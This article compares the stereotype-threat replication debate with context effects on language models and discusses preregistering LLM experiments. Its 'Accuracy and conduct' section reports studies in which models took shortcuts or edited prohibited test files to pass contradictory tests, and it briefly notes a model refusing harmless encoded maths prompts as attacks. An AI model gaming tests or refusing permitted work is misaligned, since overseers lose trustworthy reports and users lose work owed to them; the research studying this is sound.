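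Murphy separates the experience of threat from its effect on scores. A woman who worries that others will think she is bad at mathematics because she is a woman is experiencing threat, however well she does on the test. Murphy argues that this worry lowers scores only under three conditions. The situation has to activate the worry. The stakes have to be high, either because the person's future depends on the test or because a poor score would reflect badly on the group. The test also has to be hard enough to test the limits of the person's ability, so that worrying uses up working memory the questions require. On an easy test, the same worry may spur people to disprove the stereotype and do better.

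These conditions predate the failed replications. Steele and Aronson chose hard questions and varied whether students thought the test measured their ability. Murphy accepts that many early studies were too small, but adds that schools and families have since learned to counter stereotypes, partly because of this research, so instructions that worried students in the 1990s may no longer do so.

Spencer, who led the 1999 experiments on women and mathematics, goes further in a comment under Murphy's essay. He notes that Steele's first article on the idea, in 1992, was about Black students' achievement at school, not their scores in an experiment. Steele observed that Black students did worse in later schooling than White students with the same earlier results, and predicted that schools could change this by showing that they valued Black students. In 2009, Walton and Spencer combined data from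 experiments and from school programmes based on the theory. According to Spencer, Black students did better than White students with the same earlier results when threat was low.

If Spencer is right, the large replications tested only one consequence of the theory. But a successful school programme is weaker evidence about threat than it may seem, because encouragement and attention could help students for reasons unrelated to threat. The 2009 analysis also drew partly on the published experiments that later proved hard to reproduce.

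Spencer also has a more specific objection to the international replication by Stoevenbelt and colleagues, although he reviewed their report and recommended publishing it. He says he has seen a preregistered reanalysis that selects participants as the original experiment did, and that it makes the results much less clear. Schmader argued for that selection rule before the replication began, which makes the objection more credible than one made afterwards. However, excluding participants widens the confidence interval, so the results could become "less clear" even if the estimate stayed near zero.

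### What the critics object to

In *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, Inzlicht (2026) answered that the claim had changed. He wrote that stereotype threat used to be an explanation of gaps in test scores and now seemed to be about "how people feel in uncomfortable rooms". He considers those feelings important, but a different subject.

Murphy's favourite new evidence comes from nine studies with more than 8,500 people, in which Kroeper, Murphy and colleagues tested a questionnaire they had developed about people's concerns over how others see their group. The studies support the claim that such concerns are common, but they don't show that the concerns lower anyone's scores, which is what the replications examined. The questionnaire could still help settle the disagreement, because researchers could use it to check Murphy's first condition. If students who read a threatening introduction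 reported more concern than the control group but scored just as well, nobody could blame the null result on a failure to activate the worry.

In replies to readers of his original essay, Inzlicht also doubted that cultural change explains the failed replications. He mentioned research suggesting that the stereotype that boys are better at mathematics was never very strong and has barely changed in recent decades.

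*On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* argues that the main question is now whether the theory can predict when activating a stereotype should reliably lower performance, rather than whether stereotype threat exists. If the effect requires a certain population or setting, its defenders should say which one and provide evidence for it.

Both sides think the discussion should continue after a null result. Murphy calls a failed replication the beginning of an inquiry, and *Registered Reports*, the introduction to a journal issue with 15 articles on replications, argues that understanding an effect includes knowing when it doesn't occur. They disagree about how much evidence a proposed condition needs before it counts as an explanation for a failed replication.

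### Do the conditions fit the evidence?

A condition can explain a failed replication only if the successful studies met it and the failed one didn't. High stakes are a weak explanation by this standard. The students in the 1995 experiments took a laboratory test that had no bearing on their future, so if the effect required consequences of that kind, it shouldn't have appeared. Murphy's broader definition of high stakes, which includes tests that reflect on one's group, covers those experiments, but it also seems to cover the Dutch replication. Flore and colleagues told students that the test measured their ability, and that people who did well on it tended to get higher grades and were more likely to pass their final exams. Half of the students then read that boys and girls performed differently.

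*Unjustified generalization* points out that the effects appear to shrink as studies become more like real high-stakes tests, citing the meta-analysis by Shewach and colleagues. This is the opposite of what the stakes condition predicts. Defenders answer that in a real exam the control group may feel threatened too, which would hide the effect. Flore and colleagues also discuss this explanation.

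That could be true, but combining it with the stakes condition makes the theory very hard to test, because a low-stakes test isn't threatening enough and no introduction can make a high-stakes test safe. Researchers would need another kind of experiment. For instance, weeks before an exam, they could randomly assign students to either a programme meant to reduce threat or an equally encouraging one that doesn't address stereotypes. They could then measure whether the first programme reduced students' concerns and compare the two groups' exam results.

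The condition on test difficulty has changed over time. According to Schreier, the 1995 paper required a sufficiently challenging test, while Steele argued in 1997 for moderate difficulty, because very easy and very hard tests reveal little about ability. Murphy now asks for a "really hard" test. The Dutch students answered about 60% of the questions correctly, so their test might meet Steele's 1997 condition but probably not Murphy's. A defender could make the condition testable by giving a range, for example by predicting that threat will lower scores when people usually get between 25% and 45% of the questions right. Without a range, a defender can always say that a test had the wrong difficulty.

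### Has the culture changed?

Cultural change would explain why old studies succeeded and new ones failed. It also implies that the effect should have faded most where the stereotype has faded most. Murphy's best evidence for this is the forthcoming registered meta-analysis, in which the effects have weakened for women but not for Black people. Murphy thinks this is because stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have improved, while those about Black people's intelligence have not faded in the same way.

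Murphy gives no effect sizes. The project's aim resembles that of *Has Stereotype Threat Dissipated Over Time?* (Lewis and Michalak, 2019), a preregistered comparison of older and newer studies to find out whether the evidence had been weak from the start or something had changed.

A difference between the two groups is more informative than a general decline, because better research methods should reduce exaggerated effects in both, but the methods may not have improved equally. Most of the large preregistered replications have been on women, so the average effect on women would fall over time even if the culture had stayed the same. The studies on race would still be mostly small and selectively published. Registering a meta-analysis prevents the analysts from choosing a convenient method, but it doesn't recover missing studies. A fairer comparison would match the studies of women and Black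 people for sample size and preregistration, and would use measurements of the stereotypes themselves, since the year of a study is only a rough substitute for the culture at the time.

A second estimate may soon be available. Warne and Larsen (2024) published their methods in advance in *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans*, and they take seriously the concern that weak research has inflated the effect. If they also found a persistent effect, Murphy's result would be harder to attribute to the choices of sympathetic researchers.

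### How proposed moderators have fared

Flore and colleagues chose four moderators before collecting data. They expected threat to do more harm on harder questions and to girls who cared about mathematics, considered being a girl important to their identity, or felt anxious about mathematics. Earlier findings were inconsistent even about the direction of some of these effects. Nguyen and Ryan had found that women who identified moderately with mathematics were more affected than those who identified strongly. Some researchers had found stronger effects among women who identified strongly with their gender, some weaker effects, and others no difference.

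None of the four made a significant difference in the Dutch classrooms. The interaction p-values were 0.31 for mathematics anxiety, 0.13 for identification with mathematics and 0.37 for gender identification, and the results followed the same pattern on the easy and hard halves of the test. Flore and colleagues also tried two stricter definitions of strong identification with mathematics and still found no effect. The gender identification result is less convincing because the scale had only four questions, many students found it confusing, and its reliability was low (0.55 out of 1).

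Schreier looked for similar patterns across 92 studies with 11,608 women. Identification with the subject, the difficulty of the task, and whether the situation threatened a woman's view of herself did little to explain why some studies found larger effects than others. *The uniformity of stereotype threat* suggests that earlier findings about identification and difficulty may be false positives. The paper used earlier test scores as a stand-in for both, which is a limitation because a student can be good at a subject without caring about it.

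### Why moderators are easy to find and hard to confirm

Suppose a cue has no effect on anyone, and a researcher tests ten independent moderators at the 5% level. There is about a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), which would let the researcher report that the cue works, but only for a certain kind of person or test. It is easy to find ten moderators to test. With people, a researcher can try age, sex, anxiety, identification, test difficulty and the identity of the experimenter. With language models, a researcher can try the model, the subject, the length of the prompt, the position of the cue and the sampling settings, and each additional test takes little extra work.

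Confirming a real moderator takes much more data. Suppose that *N* people take part, half of them see the cue, and scores have a standard deviation of 1. The average effect compares two groups of *N*/2. To test whether the effect differs between, say, people who care about mathematics and people who don't, we need four groups of *N*/4, and we subtract one difference from another. The standard errors are

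$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}+\frac{2}{N}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{4}{N}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half the size, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction equally often. For example, if threat lowers scores by 0.25 standard deviations among people who care about mathematics and by 0.15 among the rest, the average effect is 0.20 (with equal-sized groups) and the interaction is 0.10. Detecting the average effect four times out of five takes about 784 people, while detecting the interaction as often takes about 12,500.

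In *Black racial identity protecting against stereotype threat on collegiate academic achievement*, Henderson randomly assigned 119 Black students to a threat or control group and found no significant average effect on a verbal test. A regression that included interaction terms was significant, and Henderson had planned from the start to study racial identity as a moderator. But if we split a sample of this size into four equal groups, an interaction has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, so a significant estimate is likely to be much too large. A regression can also be significant because of its other variables, even if the interactions contribute little.

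The 16-fold rule applies to moderators that change an effect slightly. Murphy makes a stronger claim, that threat lowers scores only when certain conditions hold. If threat lowers scores by 0.40 in half the sample and does nothing in the other half, the average effect is 0.20 but the interaction is 0.40, so detecting the interaction takes no more people than detecting the average effect. Comparing the effect of threat between two equal halves of the 1,036 Dutch girls would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. The registered tests were less sensitive because they also included the boys. The Dutch results count against a strong on-off condition among the traits Flore and colleagues measured, but they can't rule out a modest one.

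Replication Index criticises defenders of failed effects for appealing to context without saying how sensitive to context the effect would have to be. We can estimate this roughly for stereotype threat. Together, the three largest replications on women and girls are compatible with an average loss of up to about 0.07 standard deviations. Suppose threat lowers scores by 0.21 when the conditions are right, as Nguyen and Ryan's average for women suggests, and has no effect otherwise. Then the conditions were right for at most about a third of participants (0.07/0.21). If the effect is as large as the −0.82 in the 2005 experiment, the figure falls to about one in twelve. Conditions that rare would fit the data, but it would then be surprising that so many small early studies happened to meet them.

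### Testing six procedures with Black students

Researchers can also search openly for the right conditions by deciding in advance which ones to test and how to choose between them. The Psychological Science Accelerator is doing this in PSA005, its large study of Black students in the United States. The researchers identified three procedures that might increase threat and three that might reduce it. They plan to use an adaptive Bayesian design to find which contrast between the two kinds of procedure gives the strongest evidence that threat lowers scores.

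In an adaptive design of this kind, researchers begin with a probability for each possible effect, update these probabilities as results come in, and use them to decide which procedures to give to the next participants. Most of the sample can therefore go to the most promising comparison. If 2,700 students were divided equally between six procedures, each procedure would get 450, and the difference between any two would have a standard error of about 0.067. If early results favoured one pair, and the researchers ended up giving each procedure in that pair to 900 students, the standard error would fall to about 0.047.

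The most promising comparison may look promising partly by chance. Suppose 450 students received each procedure and none of the procedures had any effect. The lowest-scoring threat-increasing group would still score, on average, about 0.08 standard deviations below the highest-scoring threat-reducing group. The researchers therefore have to account for how they selected the comparison in the final analysis, or repeat it with new students.

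The plan has been public for years, but the study was apparently still unfinished when Murphy wrote in early 2026. According to *Using crowdfunding to finish the largest stereotype threat project* (Coles, 2022), the network selected the study in 2018 and was still looking for donations four years later. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the protocol, *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations* (Forscher, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), in October 2020. A reader's comment on Inzlicht's essay quotes a December 2024 update in which the network said it was working on the final analyses.

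A null result would be informative because the researchers gave themselves six chances to find an effect and designed the study to find the best case for the theory. Murphy is one of them, so it would be hard to argue that they didn't understand what a fair test requires. But the study varies the procedure used to create or reduce threat, so a null result would not tell us whether the same students would have done worse under threat on a harder test or in an exam that counted.

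### Learning which emotion suits which question

Zhao and colleagues used a similar approach with language models. Their fixed emotional sentences made little difference on average, but they wondered whether different questions benefit from different emotions. To test this form of "it depends", they learned a rule on one set of questions and applied it to another.

They first asked the model each training question six times, with a sentence expressing a different emotion each time, and recorded which answers were correct. A small neural network then learned to predict which emotion would work best from a numerical summary of the question's meaning. For each training question, it aimed to give emotion *k* the weight

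$$w_k = \frac{e^{\,r_k-\bar r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{\,r_j-\bar r}},$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bar denotes the average over the six emotions. If a model answers correctly with two emotions and wrongly with four, each of the two gets a weight of about 29% and each of the others about 11%. If all six answers are correct, or all are wrong, every emotion gets the same weight and the question provides no information about which to prefer. The models answered about 94% to 95% of the GSM8K mathematics questions correctly without any emotion, so most questions of that kind would teach the network very little.

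On unseen questions from five benchmarks, the learned rule did at least as well as the average fixed emotion and often better, though Zhao and colleagues call the gains modest. Because the questions were new, the rule could not have succeeded by memorising which emotion happened to work on each training question. This makes the result more convincing than one obtained by picking the best cue for every question after seeing the answers. It is also more encouraging than the attempts by Zheng and colleagues to predict the best persona for a question, most of which barely beat a random choice.

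However, the average fixed emotion is easy to beat. If anger usually hurts a model's performance and happiness doesn't, a rule that always chose happiness would beat the average without matching emotions to questions. A stricter comparison would be with the single emotion that did best on the training questions. It would also help to repeat the procedure with six unemotional sentences. If a rule for choosing between those worked just as well, the gain would come from picking a suitable wording and have little to do with emotion.

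### Telling a testable moderator from a rescue

A moderator proposed after a failed replication can still be right. In a well-known psychology experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, found cartoons funnier. When a large replication failed, Strack, who had led the original research, suggested that the camera recording the participants had removed the effect. His explanation was specific enough that other researchers could test it by running the experiment with and without a camera. Noah and colleagues did so in a preregistered experiment and found some support for it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Musings on Preregistration* praised the test but said it would still bet against the camera explanation.

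The camera explanation was testable because it predicted both where the effect should return and where it should stay absent. "The culture has changed" becomes testable once someone names the countries or groups in which the stereotype is still strong and predicts larger effects there. The prediction also needs to specify how much larger. Otherwise, a tiny difference in the right direction will count as a success, and the study may be too small for a failure to be informative.

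"It depends" is also a better answer when researchers can measure the condition separately from the result. If the only sign that a test was threatening enough is that scores fell, the explanation is circular. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving students a questionnaire about their concerns, or by defining a difficulty range based on how other students did on the same questions.

Each new condition should also narrow the original claim. Flore and colleagues point out that if stereotype threat affects only women who care intensely about mathematics, and only on extremely difficult tests, it may not be important enough to justify general programmes against it. A defender of the theory can't use narrow conditions to explain the null results and then cite the theory as a broad explanation of achievement gaps.

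One commenter under Murphy's essay has already offered to bet that the study of race will find an average effect on performance smaller than a correlation of 0.10, or roughly d = 0.20. Spencer asked whether Inzlicht would retract his conclusion if the study did find an effect. Defenders could make an equally useful commitment by saying, before the results appear, which of the six procedures should change scores, by how much, and what result would persuade them that the theory is wrong about test performance.

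## Where does the comparison between people and models break down?

Some context effects on language models are real and large, so we can't assume that the null results on women and mathematics carry over to models. Formatting changes that a student would barely notice have moved models' scores by tens of points. A lower score is also harder to interpret in a model than in a person, because the model may have refused to answer, or answered correctly in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. Researchers also can't treat a thousand runs of one model as a sample of a thousand participants.

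### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

In an early study, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and separators. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The largest gap for GPT-3.5 was 56 points, but its median gap across 53 tasks was only 6.4, so the well-known figures describe the worst cases. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions for 39 tasks changed the ranking of the 20 models they tested.

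Newer models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but are still affected by them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the prompts in ways meant to leave the correct answer the same. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
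|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Emotional phrase | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Synonyms | 0.1 | 4.8 | −2.7 (a gain) |

The typos were frequent, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one. The last three rows are more relevant to claims about personas and emotions. GPT-5 lost about four points with either, but it lost slightly more when the researchers only replaced words with synonyms, so its losses may have little to do with personas or emotions. But Llama 3.1 8B lost far more with the persona than with the synonyms.

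These figures come from one run per prompt, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses might be smaller in normal use. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two neighbouring models counts as a change, so this doesn't mean that weak models often overtook strong ones.

### Giving people the same changes

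People react to wording too. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested the same changes of instruction on people and five open models. Both were asked to rate how offensive a comment was or to name the emotion in a short text. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variations, which included typos, a different order of answer labels and a request to be careful. Ten people answered for each text and instruction, while each model answered 100 times.

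The researchers measured how far each variation shifted the distribution of answers, using a score that is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average may not mean that people are more sensitive, because most of it is probably noise from small groups, a problem that Li, Papay and Klinger acknowledge. Two groups of ten people would give somewhat different answers even if they read the same instruction. Changing a conjunction in the list of labels "shifted" people's offensiveness ratings by 0.31, almost as much as giving them a different set of labels to choose from (0.35).

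The effects of trivial and substantial changes differed much more for models than for people. On the same task, the conjunction shifted the models' answers by 0.03 to 0.10, while the new labels shifted them by 0.35 to 0.57. Across all the variations, the standard deviation of the shifts was 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people. This suggests people depend less on the details of an instruction, although noise in the human data could hide real differences between the variations.

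In a separate statistical test, 8 of the 18 variations significantly changed people's answers. These included reversing the order of the labels in one task and adding typos to the labels in the other, which the paper's conclusion says people resist better than models do. The instruction "Be careful with your answer" significantly changed how people labelled emotions but barely affected the models. The test treated all answers as independent, even though each person rated 20 texts, so its p-values are probably too small. Neither task has strictly correct answers, so the study compares shifts in judgement and can't show whether people or models lose more accuracy.

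### What a lower score can consist of

Refusals can sharply lower a model's score without any failure of reasoning. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition math problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, and usually explained how to decode them. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, the small open model Nemotron-7B lost 53%, and GPT-5.4 lost only 3%. The scores alone don't show that Claude and Nemotron failed for different reasons. Claude refused most of the prompts that rearranged symbols, perhaps because its safety training led it to treat them as attempted attacks, while Nemotron tried to solve the problems and failed.

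Scoring software can also miss correct answers. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four open models the same questions in five formats. One format required the answer in JSON, a notation that programs can read, with no extra markup. Microsoft's Phi-4 added markup in 85% of its replies. The software could read only 2.8% of them, and Phi-4 scored 0.7%. That score matters to anyone feeding Phi-4's replies into another program, but it is almost no evidence of what the model knows. The score of the largest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, varied by only 2.4 points between formats.

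Better scoring can remove much of an apparent context effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 wordings of the instructions. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probability it gave to each answer option, its accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Wording still mattered for individual questions. Human graders checked a sample of answers from two models across six benchmarks and found that for 27% of the questions, at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct, although these changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

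A model may also answer wrongly because it is following instructions. Gupta and colleagues' persona prompts told models to mirror a character's knowledge, and playing an ignorant character well means getting questions wrong. Romanou and colleagues found more literal imitation in programming tasks. When they split words in the prompt, models copied the stray spaces into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran even where their logic was sound. Such word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37% to 1%. To tell imitation from ignorance, a researcher can ask the model to drop the role and answer the same question again.

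Shorter reasoning is harder to spot, because the reply still looks like a real attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 83,870 questions in *Brittlebench* both with and without written reasoning. Reasoning turned 3,413 wrong answers into right ones and 1,454 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 2.3 percentage points. A cue that only led this model to skip its reasoning would lower its accuracy by about that much, and probably by more on harder questions. Researchers can check for this by comparing reply lengths, or by requiring the model to reason under both prompts.

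What remains may be a real loss of access to knowledge or skill. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated mathematics problems in a row and scored only the last one. Every open model they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on it than when given the same problem alone. They attribute the drop to the earlier reasoning drawing attention away from the final problem, and they found that some models still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems.

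People's scores combine several effects too. In the second 1995 experiment, for example, the Black women who had read the ability description also worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. But people rarely refuse a whole test, and a human marker can usually understand an answer in an unexpected format.

### A ten-point drop that is mostly refusals

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. With a persona, it gets only 700 right, so its score falls from 80% to 70%. The replies show that it refused 110 questions and answered the other 890.

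To find out what the refusals cost, we look up the same 110 questions in the run without the persona. Say the model got 88 of them right. It must then have got 712 of the other 890 right without the persona, compared with 700 with it:

$$800 - 700 = \underbrace{88}_{\text{refused}} + \underbrace{(712 - 700)}_{\text{answered}} = 88 + 12.$$

Refusals account for 88 of the 100 lost answers. If a person reads the other 12 replies and finds that seven were correct but in a form the software couldn't read, only five lost answers, or half a point of the ten-point drop, might reflect worse reasoning. A difference that small could easily be chance.

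Researchers need to compare results question by question, because accuracy on only the questions the model answered can hide the persona's effect. Here that accuracy is 700 out of 890, or 78.7%, which is close to the 80% the model scored without the persona. But suppose the model had refused mostly hard questions, and had got only 30 of those 110 right without the persona. It would then have got 770 of the other 890 right without the persona, 70 more than it got with it. Most of the drop would now come from wrong answers, although the overall score and the 78.7% would be the same.

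### What counts as a participant?

A psychology experiment with a thousand participants tests people with different abilities, histories and reactions. Running one model a thousand times is more like testing one person a thousand times. It gives a precise estimate of how that model reacts but doesn't show how much models differ. In *Brittlebench*, the persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 14.8 points and Qwen-32B's by 0.4, a difference that more runs of either model alone would not have revealed.

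Testing several models helps, but related models are not independent. They may share training data or an architecture, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. In the Bamberg study, the changes that shifted one model's answers most also tended to shift the others'. If the effects of a cue on *M* models have an average correlation of ρ, the models provide about as much information as

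$$\frac{M}{1+\rho\,(M-1)}$$

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.5, eight models are worth about 1.8, and no number of further models would bring the total above two. This is the same problem that made Flore and colleagues increase their sample because classmates resemble each other.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested seven recent models from six companies. They judged that too few to estimate how much models in general vary, so their analysis describes only those seven. Studies of a few schools have a similar limitation, but psychologists can at least define a population of schools and sample from it. It is much less clear what population a few commercial models represent.

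One advantage of models as participants is that they can answer the same question under both conditions without the first answer affecting the second, as long as each attempt starts a new conversation. People remember a test they have taken, so most stereotype threat experiments compare different people. Ozer and Nti show how much starting a new conversation matters. They asked models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and measured how steeply the models discounted delayed rewards. Telling a model it was under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the same sentence followed the model's earlier answers. The researchers think a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

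A model update can also make replication impossible. If a company changes a model without announcing it, a second team may use the same model name and prompts but test a different system. If that team finds no effect, nobody can tell whether the first result was a fluke or the model has changed. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem because cultures change too, but more slowly. Researchers who use open models can avoid it by saving the exact version, as the Bamberg team can because it chose models that run locally. For commercial models, Ozer and Nti recorded the model identifiers and the date of every call and published the transcripts, so others can check the original analysis even if they can no longer repeat the experiment.

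### Accuracy and conduct

A cue that doesn't change a model's accuracy may still affect its behavior, so claims about cheating need their own evidence. In Usman's experiment on impossible coding tasks, the smaller Qwen 3.5 model showed signs of taking a shortcut in 11 of 20 runs under "pressure" and in none of 20 when the prompt was calm. But the pressure prompt included the words "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so the model had permission. Usman also detected shortcuts by searching replies for phrases such as "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", which both appeared in that prompt, so a model that merely repeated its instructions would have counted as taking a shortcut. By a stricter measure, the model passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones in three runs under pressure and none in the calm condition, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23). When the prompt threatened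 to cut the project but didn't explicitly permit cheating, shortcut phrases appeared in only two runs. Qwen's slightly larger model also used these phrases in more runs under pressure (7 against 1), but the same objections apply.

In a stronger experiment, Ozer and Nti gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. A model could pass every test only by breaking the specification or by editing the test file, which the instructions prohibited. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%.

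Pressure raised the odds of cheating by an estimated 76%, but this preregistered result was not significant after correction for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.093). Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

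Another sentence had a far larger effect. It told the models that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that they should report the conflict. With this sentence, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, though five of them had cheated in 88% of comparable attempts without it. The sentence changes what the task asks for, so this isn't strictly a context effect. But the result shows that these models could follow the specification, and that much of the cheating depended on instructions that said the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

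Researchers need to observe how models behave, because what models say they would do can differ from what they do. When Ozer and Nti described hypothetical dilemmas, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when responding as themselves and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human impulses. The increase may be another case of models playing a character. GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas, with or without that instruction, but it cheated in most of the real coding tasks.

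## Can an experiment on a language model be preregistered?

Researchers can preregister an experiment on a language model, but the date on the plan proves less than it does for an experiment on people, because researchers can privately run the whole experiment before registering it. To address this, they can register the plan before the model they will test is released, or use questions they haven't yet seen.

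### What a registered plan prevents

Preregistration makes it hard to present a surprising result as a prediction, or to swap the planned analysis for a more flattering one, without leaving evidence. It doesn't stop anyone from shelving a disappointing study, but a registered report does, because the journal commits to the study before the results exist. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the process. Reviewers first assess the question, methods and planned analysis, and can ask for changes. After data collection, they check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence, but they can't reopen the debate about the methods or reject the paper for its results.

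Neither practice makes a poor experiment informative. Researchers can register a test that is too easy to show an effect, or a comparison that doesn't separate the effect of a persona from the effect of adding words to the prompt, although reviewers of a registered report may notice such flaws.

Registered reports contain many more null results than ordinary articles. Chambers and Tzavella cite a comparison in psychology in which 56% of registered reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 4% of ordinary articles. In sport science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that registered reports supported 54% of their hypotheses and ordinary articles 79%. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

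The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples but didn't report fewer positive results or smaller effects. Publication bias could explain this, since it affects both groups. The plans may also have left researchers too much freedom, or researchers may not have followed them.

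### Why undisclosed changes matter

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 early preregistered studies with their plans. Two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that wasn't fully disclosed, most often to the analysis or to the rules for excluding data. The problem extends beyond one journal and beyond early studies. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed changes were frequent.

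Changing a plan can be sensible, for instance when the planned statistical test doesn't suit the data. But if readers don't know about the change, they will trust the result as if the researchers had fixed the analysis in advance. In the earlier example of a model that refused 110 of 1,000 questions, the persona lowered the score by ten points if refusals counted as wrong answers, and by just over one point if the researchers left them out. A team could register one of these rules, use the other without saying so, and report the result as preregistered.

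Readers can discover that a study departed from its preregistered plan only if the plan is public and specific. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a paper that called its study preregistered even though its statistical evidence didn't come from the registered plan. Critics could show this because the plan was online. By contrast, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) lists five changes to its plan, including a different statistical test and a main robustness check chosen after the researchers had seen the results. Readers can give the affected results less weight and still trust the rest.

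### Running the experiment before registering it

PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews such plans, uses six levels to rate how well a study is protected from bias caused by researchers having already seen the data. At the highest level, the data don't exist yet. At lower levels, researchers must prove, or simply promise, that they haven't accessed existing data. Experiments on released models don't fit this scale well. The model's answers may not exist when researchers submit the plan, but the researchers could have produced nearly identical ones the day before and can't prove that they didn't.

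Suppose a team privately tries 30 wordings of a persona that has no effect, and one of them gives a significant result by luck. The team can then register that wording and run it again. In an experiment on people, new participants would probably show that the result was a fluke. But a model will give much the same answers to the same questions, so if the fluke came from the choice of questions, the registered test will reproduce it.

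A registered report doesn't fully solve this. If the authors secretly know the results, the journal's promise to publish whatever they find still prevents publication bias, but it doesn't correct for the searching they did privately before submitting. Reviewers provide some protection if they demand new prompts or questions, because the authors then have to collect new data.

Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that cheap, fast experiments need it more, because researchers can so easily try variations until they get a result. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried first, and state that they haven't begun collecting data for the main test. This helps honest researchers, who may not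 realise how much earlier results influenced their choice of prompt. A dishonest team can still lie, although Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

The record also has to be public, or at least dated by someone else. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that its plan was frozen in a private repository without an independent timestamp, so readers have to take the date on trust.

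### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a four-step solution. Researchers first settle the whole procedure on current models, trying whatever they like. They then preregister it together with a rule for which future models are eligible. Next, they wait for the first eligible model to come out. Finally, they run the registered analysis on it. They can't have searched for a prompt that gives the desired result on this model, because they had no access to it. (People who work for the developer, or who have early access, are an exception.)

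Thomas and colleagues adapted the eight fields of AsPredicted, a website for short preregistrations. Most of their additions remove choices that don't arise with people:

- The plan has to define eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies, and say what happens if a new family of models appears.
- It has to include the full prompts and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.
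- It has to define a valid answer, say what to do with invalid ones, and state how many invalid answers would make the researchers abandon the model and move to the next.

The remaining fields cover the hypothesis, the formula for the outcome, the statistical tests and the number of items. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for a new model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI would have been only about ten days.

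### Testing the proposal on effects that don't exist

Thomas and colleagues tested whether this would stop a determined researcher, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the team assumed the correct share of AI reviews was 0%. In the second, models judged which day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries had fewer calories. Each pair came from consecutive days without any intervention, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

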